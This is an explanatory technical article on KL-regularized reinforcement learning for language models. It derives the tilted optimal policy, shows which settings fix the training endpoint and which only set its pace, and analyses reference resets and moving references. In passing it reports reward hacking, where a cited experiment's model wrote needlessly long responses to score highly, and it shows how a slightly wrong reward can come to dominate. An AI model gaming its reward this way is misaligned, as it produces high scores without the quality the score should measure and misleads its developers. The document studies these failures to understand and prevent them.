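# Which settings decide where KL-regularized fine-tuning ends, and which only set its speed

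## The KL-regularized objective and the two kinds of setting

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. To fine-tune one by reinforcement learning, developers sample responses from it, give each response a score (the reward), and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check with a definite result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Alignment fine-tuning usually adds a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, and developers must choose the penalty's weight along with many other numerical settings.

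Some of those numbers determine which model training would reach if it ran forever, while others change only how fast and how smoothly it gets there. A developer who wants the model to stay closer to its starting point gains nothing lasting from a setting that only slows training.

### Policy, reward, reference and divergence

The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. It gives response y the probability π(y). For an image generator, y is an image. The reward r(y) is a single number. The mathematics applies to each prompt separately, so the prompt stays fixed from here on.

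Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy that maximizes average reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among the responses that tie for first place. Without ties, the model would answer each prompt in only one way, even if r captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers had already seen milder forms of this collapse, namely repetition and lost fluency, in translation, summarization and dialogue.

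The usual remedy is to penalize distance from a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is normally a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes them than π_ref does. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, positive otherwise, and infinite if π gives any probability to a response whose reference probability is zero. It is not symmetric. With a 50/50 split as the first distribution and an 80/20 split as the second, the divergence is 0.223, and with the order reversed it is 0.193. Fine-tuning normally puts the trained policy first, as here, because the samples come from that policy.

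### The objective and its optimum

Put together, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. The *KL coefficient* β is a positive number that fixes how much reward one unit of divergence costs. RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in the source of r, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Not every current recipe keeps the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models whose developers trained without it. That amounts to β = 0, and the derivation below, which divides by β, does not cover it.

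The optimum has an exact formula, and getting to it takes a few lines of rearrangement. First bring both terms under one average:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ]

The last two terms inside the bracket are, up to sign, the logarithm of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). These products are weights and need not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

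π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back turns the whole objective into a single divergence plus a constant:

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_β) + β · log Z

Z does not depend on π, so training can affect only the first term. That term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the only maximizer. This *tilted policy* is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

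*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the argument follows from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so it requires no calculus or convexity theory. The one condition is that Z is finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had it by the 2000s. By Dymetman's account, the people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

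The last equation also implies that any policy falls short of the best attainable J by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted policy. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same equality for problems with many successive decisions.

When β is large, the tilted policy stays close to the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those to which the reference gives nonzero probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, includes this qualification. A response with reference probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

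### Two responses, A and B

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses. Response A has reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and response B has reference probability 0.2 and reward 1. The weight of A is 0.8 at every β, because exp(0) = 1. The weight of B is 0.2 · exp(1/β), which is about 0.544 at β = 1, so B's share of the total weight there is 0.544/1.344, or about 0.405.

| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of B | Log-odds of B |
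|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.386 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.544 | 0.405 | −0.386 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.478 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 10.920 | 0.932 | 2.614 |

At β = 1, the tilted policy has an average reward of 0.405 and a divergence penalty of 0.109, so its objective value is about 0.295. The untouched reference has an average reward of 0.2 and no penalty, so its objective value is 0.2. The gap of 0.095 equals the divergence of the reference from the tilted policy, as the identity requires.

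The last column gives the *log-odds* of B, meaning the logarithm of B's probability divided by A's. On this scale the effect of β is plain addition:

log-odds at the optimum = log-odds at the reference + (reward of B − reward of A) / β

Z cancels because it divides both probabilities. The reference log-odds are log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, and the three values of β add 1, 2 and 4 to this.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that under this rule two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference, however small β becomes. When rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the difference, so under a weak penalty even an ordinary difference puts nearly all the probability on one answer. The coefficients used in practice are easily small enough to have this effect. Vojnovic and Yun (2025),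 in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, cite 0.04 as the default in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. In the example, β = 0.04 adds 25 to the log-odds of B, which reduces the probability of A to about 1 in 18 billion.

The two-response example also covers tasks with many responses if the reward is 1 for every correct response and 0 for every wrong one. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so A can stand for all the wrong responses and B for all the correct ones, with 0.2 as the model's success rate before fine-tuning.

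### Endpoint settings and pace settings

Nobody can compute the tilted policy of a real language model directly, because Z is a sum over all possible texts. Training instead approaches it through repeated small updates. A *fixed point* of this procedure is a policy that the update leaves unchanged, and if the procedure converges, it usually converges to a fixed point.

Vojnovic and Yun use this idea to study GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. They look for a policy that is still the best choice when the samples come from that policy. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows the same algorithm round by round with rewards of 0 and 1, assuming each round's optimization is exact. The success rate after each round is a function of the rate before it, and these rates converge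 to a limit that depends on β and the reference's success rate. Because GRPO also rescales the rewards during training, this limit differs from the tilted policy in the table.

An *endpoint setting* affects which policy training converges to, while a *pace setting* affects only the speed or stability of convergence. To tell which kind a setting is, one can change it alone, train to convergence, and check whether training converges to a different policy.

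The reward scale is an endpoint setting. If B earns 2 instead of 1 and β stays at 1, the log-odds rise by 2 and B ends at 0.649, as it did with β = 0.5 and the original reward. Doubling the reward is equivalent to halving β, and in general the optimum depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Korbak and colleagues note that β "can be absorbed into r". Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, since the constant cancels. A published value of β is hard to interpret without the range of the rewards. For example, a coefficient of 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1 gives the same optimal policy as a coefficient of 1 with those rewards multiplied by ten.

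A setting's name is a poor guide to whether it decides where fine-tuning ends or only how fast it gets there. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017), the same symbol, called the "learning rate", sets the weight of a fixed regularizer in one equation and the weight of the distance from the previous iterate in another. An update can contain both kinds of penalty, each with its own coefficient.

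Whether a setting changes the endpoint also depends on the algorithm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies linear regression with more unknowns than data points, where infinitely many solutions fit perfectly. When gradient descent converges to a perfect fit, it reaches the one nearest its starting point, whatever the step size. The same holds for mirror descent, which replaces ordinary distance with another measure, such as KL divergence. Natural gradient descent matches mirror descent as the steps become infinitely small, but with steps of ordinary size it reached different solutions for different step sizes in an example with one data point and two unknowns. Step size was therefore a pace setting for gradient descent and mirror descent, but an endpoint setting for natural gradient descent.

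Those regression problems have many optima, whereas the KL-regularized objective with a positive β has exactly one. GX-Chen and colleagues hold that this target depends on the reward, the reference, the type of regularizer and its strength, whatever the optimization algorithm. Korbak and colleagues likewise separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that either can fail on its own. If training maximized J over all possible policies, only these four settings would decide where it ends. But *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* observes that commonly used algorithms optimize stand-ins that only approximate J. A neural network may also be unable to represent the tilted policy. Because of either gap, other settings can affect the limit.

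### Limits and actual runs

The test applies to the limit, but a real run may stop long before reaching it. Two runs that differ only in a pace setting can look different after a thousand updates. In the example, one might have brought B to 0.25 and the other to 0.40, with both on the way to 0.405. Comparing the runs at a fixed number of updates would make this look like a difference in endpoint.

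*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules that in theory share the same optimum at every stage, provided each earlier stage has converged. One repeatedly replaced the reference policy with the current policy. The other kept the original reference and divided β by 1, then 2, then 3. In the experiment, shrinking β worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as replacing the reference. The paper's explanation is that the more recent reference kept the policy close to the region where the reward model was still accurate. This is plausible, and it concerns the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum does not describe.

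Extrapolation is one way round the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve of pass rate against compute to training runs totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. One parameter of the curve is its *asymptote*, the performance it predicts for unlimited compute, and two others describe how quickly a run approaches it. This is close to the division between endpoint and pace, but their basic algorithm has no KL term. An asymptote is also a score, which very different policies can share, so two runs with equal asymptotes may still be heading for different endpoints. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the curve to sort training choices into those that can raise the asymptote and those that more directly alter efficiency. It lists numerical precision under efficiency, although Khatri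 and colleagues had found that higher precision in the model's last layer raised the asymptote considerably.

Nine settings recur in reports of fine-tuning. Only the first three appear in the formula for the tilted policy. Whether the other six can change the limit depends on the update that uses them.

- The KL coefficient β.
- The reference policy, including whether it stays the same throughout training.
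- The reward scale, including any normalization in the training code.
- The step size η, which governs how far one update may move the policy.
- Training length, in updates or in passes over the prompts.
- Clipping, a cap on how far an update can profit from changing a response's probability relative to the *sampler*, the copy of the policy that generated the training data.
- Batch size, the number of responses behind each update.
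- The KL estimator, the formula that stands in for the exact divergence, since the training code sees only a sample of responses.
- For diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, the noise schedule, which fixes how much noise is present at each step.

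## Updates with a fixed reference: what the KL coefficient and the step size each do

Training approaches the tilted policy through small updates, each of which usually includes its own penalty against moving too far at once. The step size η sets the weight of that penalty.

### Proximal steps and mirror descent

A *proximal step* moves to the point with the highest value of the objective after a charge for distance from the current point. For policies, with KL divergence as the distance, the step from the current policy π_t is

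π_{t+1} = the policy π with the highest J(π) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

A large η makes movement cheap and a small η makes it expensive.

*Mirror descent* penalizes distance in the same way, but it replaces the objective with a linear approximation at the current point. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) explains that this becomes gradient descent when the penalty is squared Euclidean distance. With KL divergence, the step multiplies each probability by the exponential of η times its gradient, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

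The average reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so it is already a straight-line function of the policy and the approximation changes nothing. If reward were the whole objective, both kinds of step would give

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · r(y))

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". In the two-response example, every such step adds η to the log-odds of B, without end. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the iteration converges to the base model restricted to its highest-reward responses, for any positive η. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, proves convergence for problems with many successive decisions, with a constant step size as large as one likes. So η affects only the pace here, and small steps end just as far from the base model as large ones. Staying close to the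 previous policy is no substitute for staying close to the reference.

### Two penalties in one update

To keep the policy near the reference as well, the update needs both penalties:

π_{t+1} = the policy π with the highest E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) call this *magnetic mirror descent* in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. The magnet is the reference policy, and every update pulls the current policy towards it, however far that policy has moved.

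The closed form follows from the same rearrangement as the tilted policy. Bring everything under one average:

−(β + 1/η) · E_π[ log π(y) − (log π_t(y) + ηβ · log π_ref(y) + η · r(y)) / (1 + ηβ) ]

The fraction is the logarithm of a positive weight for each response. As before, the only maximizer is the distribution proportional to these weights:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · r(y)) ]^(1/(1+ηβ))

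At the fixed point, π_{t+1} and π_t are the same policy π. Raising both sides of the update to the power 1 + ηβ and cancelling one factor of π leaves π^(ηβ) ∝ π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(η · r). Taking the root of order ηβ gives the tilted policy π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), which does not depend on the step size η.

The penalty for moving away from the current policy is zero if the policy stays put and positive otherwise. If the current policy already maximizes J, any move lowers J and also incurs this penalty, so staying put is best whatever η is. The same holds for any other penalty that is zero at the current policy and never negative.

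The cancellation requires π to give every response nonzero probability. A response with probability zero stays at zero under the update, so the tilted policy restricted to any subset of responses is also a fixed point. Starting from the reference rules out these additional fixed points, provided the reference gives every response nonzero probability.

### How fast the gap closes

In log-odds, the update is a weighted average. Write ℓ_t for the log-odds of B after t updates and ℓ* for its value at the tilted policy, which is the reference log-odds plus 1/β. Taking logarithms of the closed form and subtracting A from B gives

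ℓ_{t+1} = (ℓ_t + ηβ · ℓ*) / (1 + ηβ)

and subtracting ℓ* from both sides gives

ℓ_{t+1} − ℓ* = (ℓ_t − ℓ*) / (1 + ηβ)

Every update shrinks the gap by the same factor. In optimization this is called *linear* convergence, although the gap falls exponentially. At β = 0.5, the gap starts at 2. With η = 1, each update divides the gap by 1.5, so it falls a hundredfold in 12 updates. With η = 0.1, each update divides it by 1.05, and the same reduction takes 95 updates.

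| Updates | Probability of B, η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.327 | 0.570 |
| 5 | 0.278 | 0.587 | 0.649 |
| 12 | 0.378 | 0.645 | 0.649 |
| 95 | 0.644 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Limit | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.649 |

Sokota and colleagues prove a much more general result. In the notation used here, each update multiplies the divergence KL(π_β ‖ π_t) by at most 1/(1 + ηβ), provided that η is no larger than β/L². The constant L bounds how quickly the reward gradient changes as the policy changes. With a fixed reward the gradient does not change, so the condition holds for every η. The condition does restrict the step size in games, where each player's reward depends on an opponent who is also learning. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) carries the result over to language models. The bound is loose for the two-response problem. With η = 1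 and β = 0.5, the first update cuts the divergence from 0.474 to 0.215, which is 45 percent of its starting value, while the theorem guarantees only that it falls to 67 percent or less.

### The KL coefficient changes the speed too

Changing β moves the endpoint and also affects the speed, because the factor 1/(1 + ηβ) contains β as well as η. Changing η affects only the speed. With η = 1, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes 7 updates at β = 1, 21 at β = 0.25 and 118 at β = 0.04.

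A weaker penalty makes the first update larger. That update raises the log-odds of B by η/(1 + ηβ), which with η = 1 is 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.04. But at β = 0.04 the log-odds must rise by 25 in total, instead of 1, so each update covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. To change the endpoint without changing that fraction, a developer would have to raise η as β falls so that ηβ stays constant.

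Doubling every reward has the same effect on the endpoint as halving β, but the speeds differ because the factor depends on β and not on the reward scale. With η = 1, rewards of 0 and 2 at β = 1 lead to 0.649, as do rewards of 0 and 1 at β = 0.5, but a hundredfold reduction takes 7 updates in the first case and 12 in the second. The two runs match update for update only if the one with the smaller β also has twice the step size.

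He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, apply the two-penalty update to language models but parameterize it differently. They set a total weight, here called w, and split it between the reference penalty, which has a share α, and the penalty for leaving the previous policy, which has the rest. In the notation used here, β = αw and 1/η = (1 − α)w. When these are substituted into the factor, w cancels and leaves 1 − α. Changing w therefore moves the endpoint without changing the rate, while changing α affects both.

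In one test, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness with w = 0.05 and varied α. Lower values gave better results and longer responses. At α = 0, with no anchor, the model wrote needlessly long responses and failed to end 8 percent of them properly. He and colleagues classify this as reward hacking (a high score without the quality that the score should measure). They attribute the benefit of a small α to using a blend of the original and current policies as the reference, which moves closer to the optimum during training. The blend moves, but its fixed point is still the original reference tilted with coefficient αw. At α = 0.1 that coefficient is only 0.005, and the weaker anchor would by itself explain part of the higher reward.

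The comparison that He and colleagues make with other algorithms leaves the same question open. For the two-penalty method, it plots reward against divergence from the blend, and a policy that has drifted far from the original model can be close to a blend that has drifted with it. They also found that the win rate was robust to changes in w at α = 0.1, although w should move the endpoint. This result is not evidence against the formula, because win rate is a coarse measure and runs that stopped early would also have similar win rates.

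### When a large step prevents convergence

The two-penalty update keeps the reference penalty whole. An alternative applies the straight-line approximation to all of J, including that penalty. In effect it evaluates the penalty at the current policy, subtracts it from the reward, and takes a mirror-descent step on the result:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · r(y))

This *explicit* update has the same fixed point, but in the example it multiplies the log-odds gap by 1 − ηβ, which can be negative. When ηβ is between 1 and 2, the policy overshoots at every update but still converges. At exactly 2 it alternates between two policies, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. With β = 0.5, the policy therefore converges only if the step size is below 4.

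| η | Factor | Probability of B after 1, 2 and 3 updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.405, 0.528, 0.590 | converges to 0.649 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.649, 0.649, 0.649 | arrives in one update |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.834, 0.528, 0.703 | converges, alternating sides |
| 4 | −1 | 0.932, 0.200, 0.932 | cycles |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.974, 0.020, 0.999 | diverges |

With η = 5, the tilted policy is still a fixed point, but it is unstable because any small error grows. The step size doesn't change the endpoint, but it determines whether training reaches it. Similarly, *Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems* (2025) proves that for any constant step size chosen in advance, there are least-squares problems in which every solution is an unstable fixed point.

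Sokota and colleagues show that a two-penalty update with step size η is identical to an explicit update with step size η/(1 + ηβ). Keeping the reference penalty whole therefore limits the equivalent explicit step size to less than 1/β, however large η becomes, so that explicit update never overshoots.

The cap matters most when the penalty is strong. At the common coefficient of 0.04, the explicit update diverges only above η = 50. A single step of that size would add 50 to the log-odds of B, twice the total distance of 25, so few people using exact updates would choose it by accident.

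*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) covers a method of the explicit type. Natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, it is the same as mirror descent under KL divergence. Entropy regularization rewards randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The convergence result holds for a wide range of step sizes, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) list its convergence factor as 1 − ηβ in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*.

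### Problems with many decisions

So far, each response has been a single decision with a fixed reward. When a model works through a task in stages, the value of an early decision depends on how the policy handles later ones, so it changes as the policy changes. The usual theory multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each stage of delay. The *action value* of a decision is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow, minus the discounted penalties.

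Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study the two-penalty update with action values in place of r. They prove that, for any positive η, a bound on the largest error in the action values shrinks at every update by the factor

1 − (1 − γ) · ηβ/(1 + ηβ)

With γ = 0, this factor is 1/(1 + ηβ). With γ close to 1, convergence is slower and large steps help less, because even an infinite η only multiplies the bound by γ per update. At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, reducing the bound a hundredfold takes 965 updates with η = 0.1, 136 with η = 1, and 44 with an infinite η, and all three converge to the same limit.

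The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, a convex regularizer, exact action values and an exact solution of each update. Zhan and colleagues list KL divergence from a reference as one such regularizer. Because it is also strongly convex, the policy converges as well as its values.

Zhan and colleagues then relax exactness. Suppose that every estimated action value is within ε of the truth. The error falls at the same rate as before until it reaches a floor. If the updates themselves are exact, the floor on the action-value error is at most

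γε/(1 − γ) · (2 + γε/(β(1 − γ)))

which does not contain η. An earlier bound, which they improve on, had the term 2γ/(ηβ) in the second bracket and so grew without limit as the step size shrank. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.5, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the old bound is 3.42 and the new one is 0.196. The apparent harm from small steps came from the proof technique.

When there are errors in solving the update, the corresponding bound has one term that grows as the step size η shrinks and another, on the distance to the optimal policy, that grows with η. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the step size changes the policy training settles on, but there is no longer a guarantee that it doesn't.

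An estimate can also be poor at first without changing the endpoint, as long as its errors die out as the policy settles. Chen and colleagues analyse a method that updates its action values only once for each change of the policy, so the values always lag behind. When those updates use the exact rules of the environment, the method still converges linearly to the optimum for any constant step size.

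### Where neural networks depart from the theory

The results above assume exact updates, a set of available policies that contains the optimum, and a nonzero probability for every response. All three assumptions hold only loosely for language models, and each departure has different consequences.

The closed form for the exact update needs the same kind of uncomputable sum as the tilted policy, so Tomar and colleagues approximate each update with several gradient steps. They point out that a single step would ignore the penalty for leaving the previous policy, because that penalty has zero gradient where the step starts. The penalty's weight, 1/η, would then have no effect, and the optimizer's learning rate would set the step size.

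Stopping an update early does not move the fixed point. Every correct gradient is zero at the optimum of J, so a policy there stays put whether an update takes one gradient step or a hundred. Stopping early can, however, drastically change the pace of convergence. If the log-odds is the model's only parameter and p is the current probability of B, each step of plain gradient ascent multiplies the gap to the optimum by 1 − ηβ · p(1 − p). At β = 0.04 the tilted policy gives A almost no probability, so p(1 − p) is tiny near the endpoint. With a learning rate of 1, each step there closes about two trillionths of the remaining gap. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that exact gradients with entropy regularization give linear convergence to the regularized optimum, but as this example shows, linear convergence can still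 be too slow to be useful in practice.

Some approximations alter the problem that each update solves. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, examine a shortcut that the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used, which replaces the logarithm of the normalizing sum with a multiple of the average reward. The method penalizes only distance from the previous policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the shortcut is equivalent to adding a second penalty on that distance, which penalizes large changes in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. With η = 10 and starting probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the exact update would cut the probability of A to about 0.0002, while the shortcut cuts it to about 0.09. The extra penalty is zero at the current policy, so by the argument given earlier,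 the two-penalty update would still end at the tilted policy if this penalty were added, but would approach it more slowly.

A persistent error in the reward is more serious because it has the same effect as changing the reward. If the estimate overstates B's advantage by δ, the endpoint moves by δ/β on the log-odds scale. An error of 0.05 shifts it by 0.1 at β = 0.5 and by 1.25 at β = 0.04. Random sampling noise is different because it may average out.

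**A policy class that contains the optimum.** Xu and colleagues assume that the network can represent the target of each update. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) drops this assumption and proves convergence only up to an error that reflects what the chosen functions cannot express. If the class does not contain the optimum, the best policy it can represent is still a fixed point for every η, because no other policy in the class has a higher J and staying put incurs no penalty for changing the policy. However, there may be other fixed points.

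The step size can decide where training ends even when the model can represent the optimum, as an artificial case shows. Let β be 0.5, and suppose a model can represent only two policies, the reference with B at 0.2 and the tilted policy with B at 0.649. Moving from the reference to the tilted policy raises J by 0.212 but incurs a penalty of 0.474/η. If η is below about 2.24, the penalty exceeds the gain and the model never leaves the reference, while a larger η lets it jump to the optimum in one update. Real networks change continuously, so they don't face such a stark gap, but they can get stuck where every small change makes J worse. The step size can then determine which of several stopping points a run reaches.

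**Full support.** Language models satisfy the full-support assumption in theory because, as Xu and colleagues note, the softmax function, which converts a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every possible token (a word or piece of a word) a probability above zero. But the model learns only from responses it samples during training. Suppose the correct response has a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 1, while every other response has a reward of 0. At β = 0.04, the tilted policy gives the correct response a probability of about 0.07. A run that draws a million responses from the reference has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. Without that sample, no choice of η will bring the policy to the endpoint that β and the reference define.

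## Updates with a moving reference: when the KL coefficient stops fixing the endpoint

The reference has stayed fixed so far, but many recipes change it during training. In the simplest case, the training code copies the current policy into the reference before each update. The penalties with coefficients β and 1/η then measure distance from the same policy, so only the sum β + 1/η matters, and β becomes part of the step size.

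### The latest policy as the reference

Suppose β is the only penalty. It then does the job of 1/η, and each update is the mirror-descent step on the reward alone from the last section. Over t updates the factors exp(r/β) accumulate:

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(ηt · r(y)), with η = 1/β

This is the tilted policy of the original model at coefficient β/t. We call β/t the run's *effective β*, meaning the coefficient whose tilted policy equals the policy the run has reached. It falls towards zero as training continues, so B's probability approaches 1 whatever β is. That probability reaches 0.9987 after 4 updates at β = 0.5 and after 40 updates at β = 5. A run that stops early keeps a positive effective β, so limiting training length can substitute for a penalty.

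If the reward estimate changes between updates, the exponent in the same formula contains the sum of all the estimates so far, which is t times their average, so independent errors partly cancel. For example, if B's true advantage is 1 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically off by 0.1. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) proves a similar result for action values in problems with many decisions. Its bound on the final error contains the size of the average error, whereas the usual bound without a KL penalty adds up the sizes of the separate errors, so opposite errors cannot cancel.

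With a fixed reference, the policy averages estimates over fewer updates. When the two-penalty update is unrolled, the weight on an estimate made j updates earlier shrinks as (1 + ηβ)^(−j), so the average effectively covers the last 1/(ηβ) updates, or 20 at η = 0.1 and β = 0.5. Noise therefore keeps the policy fluctuating around the tilted policy, and a smaller η reduces the fluctuation. A persistent error doesn't cancel under either scheme, but the shift it causes is limited with a fixed reference and grows with every update when the reference moves.

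### Periodic resets

A *reference reset* replaces the reference with the current policy at intervals. Call the training between two resets a round. If training solves each round completely, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more, and m rounds at β end exactly where one round at β/m would. In the two-response example with β = 0.5:

| Rounds | Effective β | Probability of B | Divergence from the round's own reference | Divergence from the original model |
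|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.932 | 0.225 | 1.266 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.990 | 0.041 | 1.541 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9987 | 0.006 | 1.597 |

The number of resets therefore helps determine the endpoint, as long as it is finite. If the resets never stop, the model converges to the highest-reward response for every β. Logged KL divergence can mislead if it is measured against the current reference. In the table, that divergence falls to 0.006 by the fourth round, although the model's divergence from the original reference is by then close to its maximum of log 5, or 1.609.

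Resetting the reference can even make the step size affect the endpoint. Suppose a developer resets the reference three times, after five updates each, then leaves it fixed and trains to convergence at β = 0.5. B ends at 0.997 with η = 1 and at 0.871 with η = 0.1. Each of the three short rounds covers 87 percent of the distance to its endpoint with the larger step size, but only 22 percent with the smaller one. The final round doesn't remove this difference because its reference depends on how far the earlier rounds got.

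Losing the fixed reference matters most when the reward is slightly wrong. Suppose a third response, C, has a reference probability of 0.0001 and a mistaken reward of 1.05. With a fixed reference and β = 0.5, C ends at about 0.04 percent, so the error does little harm. With a moving reference, each further round multiplies C's probability relative to B's by exp(0.1). After 77 rounds C is more probable than B, and eventually its probability approaches 1.

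### Resets in language-model training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a recipe Liu and colleagues published in 2025, made resets popular for reasoning models. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), RLVR training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same tendency and the same remedy, a reset in which the training code periodically copies a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference and restarts the optimizer's internal state.

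Convergence to the tilted policy would produce this kind of stall, because updates stop there even though higher-reward policies exist. If that was the cause, resetting the reference set a new endpoint further from the original model, rather than helping training reach the old one. But the optimizer was also restarted, which could help by itself.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that resets do more than shift the endpoint, because a smaller β with a fixed reference didn't do as well for three of the four models tested. The models summarized Reddit posts, and a larger reward model judged the summaries. For a model with one billion parameters, the fixed-reference runs tried β from 0.03 to 0.08 and the reset runs from 0.2 to 0.4. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2 percent of the time with a fixed reference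 and 78.1 percent with resets. With resets, two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and a fourth, which won 82.5 percent of the time with a fixed reference, lost half a point.

In theory, five rounds at a coefficient of 0.25 produce the same policy as one round at 0.05, so any judge should score them the same. But no fixed coefficient matched the scores from resetting the reference, so some of these runs cannot have reached their theoretical optimum. On a set of general instructions, however, resets scored within a point of a fixed reference for two model sizes and 3.6 points below it for the largest.

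### A reference that trails behind the policy

The reference can also follow the policy as a moving average instead of jumping to it. After each update, it keeps a share c of its old value and takes the rest from the policy. At a fixed point the reference must stop changing, which happens only when it equals the policy. But the KL penalty then has zero gradient, so the reward still changes the policy as long as responses with different rewards have positive probability. Under that condition, there is no fixed point.

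The drift has a steady speed if the average is taken on the log-odds scale. Combining it with the two-penalty update from the last section gives, after a short start-up phase,

lag of the reference behind the policy = η / ( ηβ + (1 − c)(1 + ηβ) )

drift per update = (1 − c) · lag

With β = 0.5, η = 1 and c = 0.99, the lag is 1.94 and the drift is 0.0194 per update. This is about as fast as fully solving one round every hundred updates, and B passes 0.9987 after about 315 updates. Halving β nearly doubles the drift. The drift stops only when c = 1, which keeps the reference fixed.

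In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) analyse the moving policy and reference in terms of a network's weights, assuming that the gradient and curvature change very slowly. They find that the lag between the two stays bounded if the product of the learning rate, β and the largest curvature is below 1 + c. At c = 1 the threshold is 2, the same as for the explicit update with a fixed reference. Even with a bounded lag, the policy and reference can move without limit while staying a constant distance apart, because the closed form for the weights contains a term that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

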